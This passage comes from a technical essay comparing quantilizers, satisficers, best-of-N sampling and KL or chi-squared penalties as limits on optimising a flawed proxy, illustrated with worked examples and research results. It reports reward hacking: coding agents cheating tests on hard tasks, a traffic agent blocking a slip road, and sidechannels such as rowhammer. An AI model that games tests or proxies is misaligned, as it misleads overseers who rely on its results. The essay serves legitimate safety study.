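Designers can choose q according to how much risk they accept, but in January 2016 Taylor offered another interpretation of quantilizers in which the agent can calculate q. The agent treats U as an estimate of V and knows only that the error averages at most k under D. It picks the policy whose true value would be highest if the errors lay wherever they hurt that policy most.

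To find the worst case, imagine an adversary who decides where the errors go. The adversary would never make an action better than its proxy score, so only overvaluation matters. The total overvaluation, weighted by D, can't exceed k. The adversary does most damage by putting all of it on the action with the highest density ratio. If that ratio is r, the agent loses r × k, so its guaranteed true value is

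expected proxy score − r × k.

By the optimality theorem, the best policy for any given r is the quantilizer with q = 1/r. The agent then only has to find the q that maximizes the expected proxy score minus k/q. Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, which has a value of zero, so it acts only if the best guaranteed value is positive.

For the three outputs, k is 0.0048, and the quantilizer gives these results:

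| q | Chance of A, B, C | Expected proxy score | Expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.0048 | 0.547 | 0.743 |
| 0.51 | 0.96, 0, 0.04 | 0.621 | 0.0094 | 0.611 | 0.880 |
| 0.25 | 0.92, 0, 0.08 | 0.622 | 0.0192 | 0.602 | 0.860 |
| 0.02 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.640 | 0.24 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The expected hidden cost is exactly k/q in every row. At q = 0.25, for instance, it is 0.0048/0.25 = 0.0192. The cost reaches the k/q bound because all of it comes from C, which ranks first and is therefore always fully included in the top fraction q.

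As q falls from 1 to 0.51, the agent stops producing B and the true value rises from 0.743 to 0.880. Below 0.51, any probability C gains comes from A, and the true value falls to 0.4. The expected proxy score rises throughout, so an engineer who watched only the proxy would keep lowering q. The guaranteed value, which the agent can calculate from U, D and k, also peaks at 0.51. It is well below the true value in the first three rows because the proxy undervalues A and B, which a worst-case calculation can't assume.

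The two peaks need not coincide in other problems. In this one, the agent also doesn't need a precise estimate of k to choose q, since any estimate between 0.0004 and about 0.072 leads to the same q of 0.51. A higher estimate makes it imitate D, which is safe but wasteful. An estimate below 0.0004, less than a twelfth of the correct figure, makes it choose C every time. Underestimating k is therefore the more dangerous mistake, and it is easy to make when most of the hidden cost lies in something as rare as C.

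### A satisficer that samples from D

A satisficer is exactly a quantilizer if it draws actions from D until one passes its threshold, then takes that one. The actions that pass keep their relative probabilities, so the agent takes each of them with probability D(a)/q, where q is the chance that a single draw passes. It needs no special rule for ties, because actions with the same score all pass or all fail.

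Each threshold in the earlier satisficer example corresponds to a value of q. A threshold of 0.45 gives a q of 1, and 0.63 gives 0.02. At 0.60, A and C pass, q is 0.51, and the expected true value is 0.880. Choosing between A and C with equal probability would give 0.65, so the improvement comes entirely from weighting them by D. At 0.65, nothing passes, and the agent keeps drawing forever.

A satisficer fixes the score and lets q vary with the task. If half of all ordinary attempts reach the threshold on an easy task but only one in a million does on a hard one, the limit on expected hidden cost rises from 2k to a million times k. The limit is therefore weaker on hard tasks, which is where the coding models that Gui tested mostly tried to cheat. A quantilizer with a fixed q keeps the same limit on a hard task but gets a lower score. Designers could also combine the two rules, so that the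 agent draws from the top fraction q and reports failure if the result is below a threshold.

Dima and colleagues also consider quantilizing a form of satisficing, though not a special case of their own algorithm, in which the agent steers towards a target range.

### Best-of-N obeys a similar limit

Best-of-N is a common way to improve a language model's answers without training it further. The system draws N outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This method resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/N, and the same kind of guarantee applies.

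Best-of-N can select an output only if it is among the N draws. An output with probability p under D appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most N × p. Best-of-N therefore makes no output more than N times as likely as it is under D, so its expected hidden cost is at most N × k.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the sharper ratio [1 − (1 − p)^N]/p to estimate how far the method moves from D. The average logarithm of this ratio is an upper bound on the KL divergence, and is itself at most log N. When every output is rare, as with long texts, the average is too high by (N − 1)/N, so best-of-100 has a KL divergence of about 3.6 from D, even though it can make some outputs nearly 100 times as likely.

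Best-of-N sampling closely resembles a quantilizer but is not identical to one. When N is large, there is about a 37% chance that none of the N draws comes from the top 1/N of D, so the system returns an output from below that range. On average, best-of-100 returns an output at the 99th percentile of D, while a 0.01-quantilizer returns one at the 99.5th. The optimality theorem implies that best-of-N cannot have a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer with q = 1/N.

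In the three-output example, best-of-4 returns A 86.5% of the time, C 7.8% and B 5.8%. Its expected true value is about 0.844, compared with 0.860 for the 0.25-quantilizer, and its expected hidden cost is 0.0186, just under the limit of 0.0192. Best-of-100 returns C 87% of the time, which lowers its expected true value to about 0.466.

The best N in this example is 4. The true value rises from 0.743 at N = 1 to 0.808, 0.835 and 0.844 at N = 2, 3 and 4, then declines. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this turning point the hacking threshold, beyond which more selection distorts the output without any gain in true reward. The paper proves that the true reward has a single peak for a broad class of cases, which makes the search for the best N manageable. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that a well-chosen N can give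 the best possible performance, but only under strict conditions on how much probability D gives to good responses. It also proves that a large N leads to reward hacking, in which the system exploits errors in the reward.

Designers can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing N outputs and choosing at random among the m with the highest scores. An output with probability p appears N × p times on average, and each appearance is chosen with probability at most 1/m, so the density ratio is at most N/m. Choosing among the top 100 of 400 draws has the same limit of 4 as best-of-4, but it approximates the 0.25-quantilizer much better because the cut-off can be estimated more accurately from 400 draws than from four.

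### The computing cost of a small q

A quantilizer that works by sampling needs about 1/q draws per action, and it has to score every one. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, compares this computation with the amount of selection it achieves, which can be measured in bits as the base-2 logarithm of 1/q. Halving q doubles the number of draws but adds only one bit, so a thousand draws give about 10 bits and a million give about 20. Jermyn doubts that drawing more samples can compete with using the same computation to train a bigger model for longer.

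Jermyn considers a language model trained on human writing and prompted to describe how a good person would accomplish the task. The model provides a D that nobody has to write down. Jermyn thinks quantilizing this model adds little, because whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful than the model also makes it more dangerous. One reader replied that this was the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that are not generative models, provided that the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need heavy filtering. Taylor's theorem supports the reader, since a smaller q loosens the limit relative to D without removing it, while an unrestricted maximiser has no limit.

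Designers can avoid making 1/q draws every time. The same reader suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs to produce a similar result in one draw. Another reader pointed out that if the training data include rewards, designers can ask the model for behaviour in the top 5% of rewards. Carey ranked recordings of people performing a task by their proxy scores and trained a network to imitate the top fraction.

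All three methods move computation from use to training, but they weaken the guarantee. Carey notes that a trained network only approximates the quantilizer's distribution, so it may perform worse than the theorem guarantees. For example, it may produce an action that was absent from the recordings, and the theorem does not limit the harm such an action could do. A small q also leaves little data to train on. One of Carey's data sets had 380 recordings of a pinball game, of which the top 1% would be about four.

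If the agent has a complete model of a small enough environment, it can calculate a quantilizing policy without sampling. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an algorithm for finite Markov decision processes, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and Kosoy concludes that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation. The result relies on an assumption about how costs add up over time, and it offers little direct help to an agent whose possible actions are all the programs or essays it could write.

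LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a design that engineers could build. That seems right for an exact quantilizer that chooses among elaborate plans with a q of one in a billion. But that description is too pessimistic for moderate values of q, since anyone who can run best-of-N on a language model can also choose at random among the top few draws.

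### Targeted impact

The basic guarantee does not distinguish between kinds of departure from D, so to gain more from the proxy, the agent must accept a looser limit on all possible hidden harms. Taylor also described a "targeted impact" version meant to ease this trade-off. As MIRI summarises it, designers specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have low impact, but do not require low impact overall. They might then get a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximising without a proportional increase in harm.

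Jermyn could not follow how this would work. The condition at the end of Taylor's argument looked identical to the one for the ordinary quantilizer, so it seemed to produce the same algorithm. Jermyn asked readers for an explanation, but none of the replies gave one.

The restriction can make a difference if designers know something about where hidden costs come from. In the three-output example, suppose they know that the cost depends only on whether an output is strong in the spurious feature, which only C is. The agent then has to limit only how often it produces C, and it can choose freely between A and B. Even if it may produce C no more often than D does, it can replace every B with an A, returning A 98% of the time and C 2% of the time, for a true value of 0.89. Its expected hidden cost is 0.0048, the same as D's. An ordinary quantilizer under an equally strict limit has q = 1, so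 it can only imitate D, and its true value is 0.743.

If the hidden cost could depend on anything about an action, the limit would have to apply to each action separately, and the agent would be an ordinary quantilizer. That may be why Jermyn saw no difference between the two. The gain comes from the designers' knowledge of which features the hidden cost can depend on. If they are wrong, nothing limits how often the agent takes a harmful action that they classed as safe.

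## The case for optimising with a penalty for distance or uncertainty

A quantilizer uses the proxy U only to rank actions, so scoring far above the cut-off gives an action no advantage over scoring just above it. This discards useful information if large differences in U usually reflect large differences in the true value V. Much language-model training instead optimises the proxy but penalises the policy for moving away from D.

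The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train a language model to earn high rewards from it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states that the penalty's main purpose is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model.

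### The KL penalty and its solution

The policy P maximises

Σ P(a) U(a) − β Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/D(a)].

The first sum is the expected proxy score. The second is the KL divergence from D, and β is its price. The best policy is D reweighted by an exponential of the score:

P*(a) = D(a) exp(U(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of D(a) exp(U(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. SITAlign's rule for choosing tokens has the same form.

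To see why this is the solution, take logarithms, which gives U(a) = β ln[P*(a)/D(a)] + β ln Z. Substituting this for U(a) turns the objective into

β ln Z − β Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/P*(a)].

The first term does not depend on P. The sum is the KL divergence of P from P*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The objective is therefore highest at P = P*.

The penalty weight β has the same units as the proxy score. *GARDO* (2025) notes that if two outputs are equally likely under D, the ratio of their probabilities under P* is exp(score gap/β), so an output that scores β higher than the other is about 2.7 times as likely. A very large β keeps the policy very close to D, and a β near zero makes it choose the highest-scoring action that D can produce. Designers can also set a budget for the KL divergence and maximise the proxy within it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues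 (2026) explain in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that this is an equivalent problem, with β determined by the budget.

For the three outputs, the penalty gives these results:

| β | Chance of A, B, C | KL divergence | Expected proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.77, 0.19, 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.92, 0.02, 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
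| 0.01 | 0.77, 0.00, 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| near 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Output C scores only 0.02 higher than A on the proxy. This difference multiplies the odds of C relative to A by 1.2 at β = 0.1, by 7.4 at β = 0.01, and by about 485 million at β = 0.001. The true value peaks near β = 0.035 and falls below D's once β is less than about 0.008.

The sensitivity comes from the exponential. Since U is V plus an error, the policy multiplies D by both exp(V/β) and exp(error/β). Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss from training on the proxy instead of V grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β.

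No β matches the true value of 0.880 that the quantilizer reaches at q = 0.51. At β = 0.025 the penalised policy has almost the same KL divergence as that quantilizer, about 0.67, and a slightly higher proxy score, but its true value is only 0.857. C is 4.1 times as likely under the penalised policy as under D, but only 1.96 times as likely under the quantilizer. The exponential weighting gives C this extra probability because its proxy score is 0.02 higher, which lowers the true value here but would raise it if C really were the best output.

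Optimising with a penalty is practical because developers do the optimisation once, in training, and then need only one draw per answer. But training has so far achieved less reward than it could at a given KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods with the highest reward theoretically possible at each KL divergence, on a summarisation task and a safety task. Three common training algorithms fell well below that limit. Best-of-N came close to it throughout, but needed almost 10,000 draws per prompt at the high end of the KL range. The comparison measures how efficiently each method raises the reward it optimises, so it does not show which is safest when that reward is flawed.

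### What a small KL divergence still permits

Every action that a quantilizer takes is 1/q times as likely as under D, so its KL divergence from D is ln(1/q), or slightly less if the action at the cut-off gets only part of its share. For a 0.01-quantilizer, that is ln 100, or about 4.6. The safety guarantee, however, comes from capping each action's density ratio at 1/q. KL divergence averages the logarithms of these ratios, so a policy with the same KL divergence can make one action much more than 1/q times as likely as under D.

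Take the earlier case of a disastrous action that D produces once in a million decisions, and consider a policy that takes it with probability 0.38 and otherwise behaves like D. Its KL divergence is

0.38 × ln(0.38/0.000001) + 0.62 × ln 0.62 ≈ 4.88 − 0.30 = 4.58.

This policy is no further from D than the quantilizer by this measure, but it makes the disaster 380,000 times as likely as D does, compared with 100 times for the quantilizer. Optimising the KL-penalised objective can produce exactly this policy if all other actions have the same score and the disastrous one scores only about 13.3β higher.

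The penalty is more effective against actions that are extremely rare. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that a reward model would overrate, and considered a policy that produced the best result 1% of the time and otherwise copied the language model Llama 2-chat. The text was so improbable that producing it even 1% of the time added 13.35 units of KL divergence, while average reward rose by about 0.026. A KL penalty would easily outweigh that gain. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed.

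The *chi-squared divergence* is a stricter measure. It is the average density ratio under the policy, minus 1:

χ² = Σ P(a) [P(a)/D(a)] − 1.

A ratio of a million counts as a million in this average but only as its logarithm, about 14, in the KL average. For each measure, the next table sets the limit at the 0.01-quantilizer's value and shows the highest probability that any policy within that limit can assign to the one-in-a-million action.

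| Measure | Limit | Highest probability of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence | 4.6 | 0.38 |

The chi-squared limit also bounds the expected hidden cost. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from D to P can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under D. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most k + s√χ², where s is the standard deviation of the hidden cost under D. Designers need to know s as well as k to use this bound, whereas a quantilizer's guarantee requires only k.

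Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, found a similar gap between the policies that the penalties produce. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a density ratio can grow to around exp(R/β) under a KL penalty, but only to around 1 + R/β if a chi-squared penalty is added. When R is ten times β, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. Huang and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. Their remedy changes one line of direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that the resulting model competes with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

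### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a chi-squared penalty on a definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations a reference policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This typically happens because optimisation moves the agent to situations that the reference policy rarely encounters, where the correlation breaks down.

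One example is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers. The aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed is correlated with shorter journeys. An agent trained only on average speed learns to block the slip road, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind it wait indefinitely.

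In the three-output example, r is 0.88. A policy that always returns C counts as reward hacking, because its true value of 0.4 is below D's 0.743. The policy with β = 0.01 does not, because its true value is 0.784, even though always returning A would give 0.9. The definition covers policies that are worse than no optimisation, but not every loss from a flawed proxy.

Let ΔU and ΔV be a policy's gains over the reference policy in proxy and true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

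ΔV ≥ (1/r) [ΔU − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. If the proxy u and the true reward v are each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, this part is u − rv and has variance 1 − r². Its average can therefore shift by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². The shift equals ΔU − rΔV, and rearranging gives the bound.

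Designers who know r can maximise the right-hand side without observing V. For the three outputs, the resulting policy returns A about 95% of the time, C about 5% of the time and never B. Its true value is 0.875, and the bound guarantees at least 0.834.

The right-hand side is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises it can't be reward hacking if the correlation is right. But the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy has a positive bound. The bound also excludes policies that reach situations the reference policy never does. The guarantee is only as good as the reference policy, which is often an imperfect imitation of people.

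### Measuring visited states as well as actions

RLHF measures how far the policy's choices differ from the reference model's in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy visits each combination of state and action, because small changes in behaviour can add up. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance at each step of leaving a safe state for an inescapable bad one, and another policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their choices in the safe state is only about 0.004. After 100 steps, however, the reference policy has a 63% chance of having left the safe state, and the other policy has an 87% chance.

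They use a construction of this kind to prove that penalties on action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement in general. For a very broad class of such penalties, there is some problem in which a policy improves on the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, since no later state depends on the answer, but they differ once an agent uses tools or works through a long task.

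The experiments compared the penalties on traffic and four other tasks. In the pandemic policy task, the proxy omits political costs, and in the insulin dosing task, it emphasises the cost of treatment. In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can earn proxy reward by standing where they all look watered. In the chatbot task, a small reward model served as the proxy and a large one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

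| Task | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
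| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy on every task. Most of the new penalty's benefit seems to come from measuring visited states. On insulin dosing, a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9, close to the chi-squared result, while both penalties on actions alone did slightly worse than the reference policy. The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is weaker. On the pandemic task, a KL penalty on visited states gave the best result, −10.24. On the chatbot task, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between runs of the KL method.

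These figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward on each task. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that designers could not choose the strength this way in practice, because they do not observe the true reward.

They also found a weakness in the implementation. Nobody can directly calculate how often a policy visits each state in a complex environment, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the agent's experience from the reference policy's and estimates the density ratio from its output. In the original code this network got too little training, and agents still entered states that the reference policy never reached. Training it longer greatly reduced such visits, although Liu and colleagues suspect the network can still miss rare states.

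Their own method maximises the true reward in the worst case, over all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. This gives a tighter bound:

ΔV ≥ rΔU − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − ΔU²).

Subtracting ΔU² reduces the policy's penalty for departures from D that raise the proxy. For the quantilizer with q = 0.51, this raises the guaranteed true value from 0.834 to 0.875, close to the actual value of 0.880. Across the five environments, the method had better worst-case returns than the original.

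Another version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many implausible worst cases. Like targeted impact, it relies on the designers knowing where errors can occur, and its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training.

### Pessimism about individual scores

A distance penalty discourages good departures from D as well as bad ones. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises this objection to the KL penalty, which limits how much a policy can learn. The paper instead proposes steering training away from sharp peaks in the reward, because under some assumptions they indicate an inaccurate proxy. At a sharp peak, small changes to the model change the score a lot.

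Another alternative is *pessimism*, a principle from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot experiment. The agent judges its options by the least favourable view that the data support. Taylor's worst-case calculation for quantilizers applies this idea to whole policies. An agent can also apply it to each action separately, by replacing the proxy score with a lower estimate:

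lower estimate = U(a) − λ × uncertainty(a).

The uncertainty is large where data are thin, and λ sets the degree of caution.

Suppose people rated 100 outputs drawn from D, of which 49 were A, 49 were B and 2 were C, and the average ratings matched the proxy scores. Statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so the agent subtracts 0.1/√n from each score, where n is the number of ratings for that output. The lower estimates are 0.606 for A, 0.466 for B and 0.569 for C. The agent therefore chooses A every time, which it can do safely because it has evidence about A in particular. It gets a true value of 0.9, which is higher than any quantilizer or KL-penalised policy gets in this example.

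But with 10,000 ratings in the same proportions, the estimates are 0.619 for A and 0.633 for C, so the agent always chooses C and gets 0.4. The extra data confirm that raters reward C's spurious feature but don't show whether they should. Pessimism therefore protects against a flawed proxy only if the uncertainty includes doubt about whether the ratings reflect the true value.

Counting ratings does not work for long texts, since almost every text is new. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate unfamiliarity instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the language model. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward and choose the highest-scoring of N answers. This reduced reward hacking in their tests.

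Yu and colleagues argue that limits on the whole distribution are too conservative because they penalise all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their own measure is more selective, but it still detects unfamiliarity rather than error. It could penalise an original and correct answer, or miss a familiar kind of answer that raters consistently overvalue.

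Designers could also train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging many reward models removes their independent errors but leaves any bias they share. This suggests a limit to relying on disagreement, because a shared bias does not make the models disagree.

The designs differ in which quantity they restrict:

| Design | What it limits | What it leaves free |
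|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | The proxy score, which must reach a threshold | The choice among all actions that pass |
| Quantilizer | The density ratio of every action, to 1/q | Harms that D already causes fairly often, which can become up to 1/q times as likely |
| KL penalty | The average logarithm of the density ratio | A very large increase in one rare action |
| Chi-squared penalty | The average density ratio | A smaller but still large increase in one rare action |
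| Pessimism about scores | Reliance on uncertain scores | Any distance from D, if the agent is confident in the score |

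## The case that limited optimisation is too weak or still unsafe

Some sceptics think an agent kept close to trusted behaviour will be too weak to be worth building, while others think an agent with enough freedom to be useful will be dangerous again. Most of their arguments concern quantilizers, whose guarantee is precise enough to attack, but much of the criticism also applies to best-of-N and distance penalties.

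### A maximiser with ten bits of choice

A 2021 forum post argued that a quantilizer is in effect a perfect maximiser that has only about log₂(1/q) bits to specify its action. At q = 0.001, that is about 10 bits, enough to pick one option from a list of 1,024. The argument implies that the quantilizer and this limited maximiser do about equally well on any goal.

The maximiser can match the quantilizer by choosing from a reproducible, computer-generated list of random draws from D. A list of 8,000 draws almost certainly contains one from the top 0.1% of D, and the first such draw is exactly what a 0.001-quantilizer would produce. A maximiser that outputs only the position of the draw it scores highest does at least as well. The position takes 13 bits, about three more than log₂(1/q), and this excess stays the same however small q is.

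The other half assumes that any strategy a program of n bits can describe has a probability of at least roughly 2⁻ⁿ under D. The best 10-bit strategy then has a probability of at least about one in a thousand. If q is no larger than that, a quantilizer working down its ranking fills its quota by the time it reaches this strategy, so it never picks a worse one.

The post concluded that quantilizers were a failure. It said that people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were not satisfied, so quantilizers, as an equivalent design, should not satisfy them either.

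The count of bits is correct, since it is the quantilizer's KL divergence from D, ln(1/q), converted to base 2. But these bits measure a departure from D, so what they can achieve depends on what D contains. Ten bits are enough to fix two characters if D is random typing on 26 letters and a space bar, whereas they can pick out the best of about a thousand coherent answers if D is a language model.

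One reader of the post illustrated this point with a humanoid robot that has to make coffee. Under random motor commands, almost every action leaves the robot twitching on the floor, so q would have to be tiny. If people instead steer the robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 succeeds every time, provided the proxy ranks successes above failures. It adds only two bits of optimisation to their behaviour, so nearly all the skill comes from D.

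The assumption about short programs also depends on D. The post defends it with the example of strategies that type a short program into another computer and then shut down. Such strategies might be common enough in random behaviour, but they may not be in human behaviour. A short program can be one that no person would run, and a quantilizer based on human behaviour would then give it no probability, while a maximiser with a short output could choose it.

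The equivalence also covers only proxy scores, not hidden costs. A maximiser with a 10-bit output has Taylor's kind of guarantee only if its options are fresh random draws from D, in which case it is best-of-1,024 sampling. With a fixed menu, it could choose the same harmful option every time.

Two systems with identical outputs may also have different side effects. A superintelligence allowed to send only two bits might affect its surroundings in another way, such as through rowhammer, an attack that corrupts computer memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells. A network trained to imitate people's better attempts may be less likely to do this, because it doesn't need a powerful search to produce the same behaviour.

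The bits argument therefore shows that quantilizers add little to the base distribution D, since 10 bits of selection cannot supply a skill that D almost entirely lacks, but it doesn't show that quantilizers are as unsafe as maximisers.

### When good results are rare

A quantilizer limits the probability of useful actions as well as harmful ones. If a fraction p of ordinary actions would do the job, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q does the job with probability at most p/q. To make it succeed every time, designers must set q no higher than p. The bound on its expected hidden harm is then at least k/p, where k is the expected hidden harm of an ordinary action.

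Suppose one trusted action in a million achieves the goal. At q = 0.5, the agent succeeds at most twice in a million attempts, which is hardly better than imitation. At q = 0.000001, it can succeed every time, but the bound on expected harm rises to a million times k. If the hidden harm is a disaster that ordinary behaviour causes once in a million decisions, the bound on the probability of disaster is 1, which rules nothing out.

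To keep the risk below one in 10,000, designers would need a D that causes the disaster less than once in 10 billion decisions. To confirm that rate by observation with 95% confidence, they would have to observe about 30 billion decisions without a disaster.

Some sceptics accept quantilizers for tasks like stacking blocks, where an attempt at the 99th percentile is good enough. But they point out that asking an AI to cure cancer means asking it to do something people almost never do, which conflicts with restricting it to things people do often.

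An empty guarantee does not mean that the agent will cause harm. Its behaviour depends on how common good and bad high-scoring actions are relative to each other. Consider a coding task in which cheating passes the tests as reliably as an honest solution, and suppose that D cheats once in 10,000 attempts. An agent that draws from D until an attempt passes gives these results:

| Chance that D solves the task honestly | Share of accepted attempts that cheat |
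|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

D cheats equally often in every row, and only task difficulty changes. Gui saw a similar pattern in coding agents, which were not quantilizers but rarely tried to cheat on easy problems. Real proxies may do worse than this on hard tasks. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

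A defender of quantilizers can reply that, even in the worst case, a quantilizer with q = p does no more expected harm than ordinary trial and error on the same task. People who kept trying ordinary actions until one worked would need 1/p attempts on average, each with an average hidden harm of k, so their total expected harm would be k/p, the same as the quantilizer's worst case. That may be acceptable for a medical problem that society would happily fund a million ordinary projects to solve. The comparison is less reassuring if people would have noticed the early harms and stopped, or would never have made so many attempts.

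Designers can also improve D. If expert behaviour succeeds once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a million, the bound falls by a factor of a thousand for the same k. Quantilizing is most useful between the extremes, where actions much better than the average are still fairly common, as output A is in the three-output example.

### When the trusted policy is weak

Penalties for distance from D have a similar problem when D performs badly. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) studied this on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. Three of the four reference policies imitated human behaviour, for example from a few demonstrations of driving or insulin dosing. The fourth had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. For each task, the penalised agent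 used whichever of Laidlaw and colleagues' distance measures worked best.

Their alternative, Preference-Based Reward Repair, corrects the proxy instead of keeping the agent near the reference policy. It trains an agent on the proxy, collects preferences between that agent's behaviour and the reference policy's, and learns a correction that mainly lowers the scores of overvalued steps. It then retrains the agent and repeats the process. The repaired rewards produced better agents than the distance penalties. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference policies were not good enough for any of the distance-based methods they considered. Repair still matched or beat the other methods when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, because the reference policy only has to provide a useful contrast with the trained agent's behaviour.

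The comparison favours repair in one respect, because the repaired agent received preferences simulated from the true reward, information the penalised agent never had. The handicap also varied between tasks in Laidlaw and colleagues' own results. On the traffic and insulin tasks, their chi-squared penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but on the pandemic task it closed only 11%. A weak D can therefore hold an agent back severely, but doesn't always.

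Repairing the reward does not remove the need to limit optimisation either. On the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent perform worse.

### A knob that seems to improve performance

Demski and Garrabrant question where a trusted distribution would come from, how designers would estimate k, and how they would choose an acceptable level of risk. Designers would set q = k/r for a chosen risk r, so accepting more risk means lowering q. Demski and Garrabrant call q "a knob to turn that will seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk" until the system fails, possibly without warning.

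The failure could be sudden. Suppose a harmful action has a probability of one in a million under D and the highest proxy score. An engineer lowers q by a factor of ten at a time and inspects 100 outputs at each setting.

| q | How often the agent takes the harmful action | Chance that the engineer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 63% |
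| 0.00001 | 1 in 10 | nearly 100% |
| 0.000001 | always | 100% |

The first two settings would probably look safe, and the proxy score would improve at each one. If the action is harmful enough, one occurrence after deployment would be too many, and inspection is unlikely to reveal the danger in time.

Designers could resist the temptation by deriving q from an estimate of the proxy's error instead of tuning it by hand, but the estimate would have to be reliable. The same objection applies to N in best-of-N and to the penalty weight β. The objection is weaker as an argument for unrestricted maximisation, which starts at the dangerous end of the range.

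Raising q towards 1 does not always make the agent safe. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Even at q = 1, where the agent imitates D, it would sometimes take actions with very bad results.

### Whether a quantilizer preserves its own limits

A quantilizer might draw an action that rewrites its own code or builds another agent, and the resulting agent might not be a quantilizer. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a quantilizer would "tile", or pass its decision rule on to its successors. A quantilizer has no special reason to preserve that rule, much as Armstrong's satisficer has no reason to remain a satisficer.

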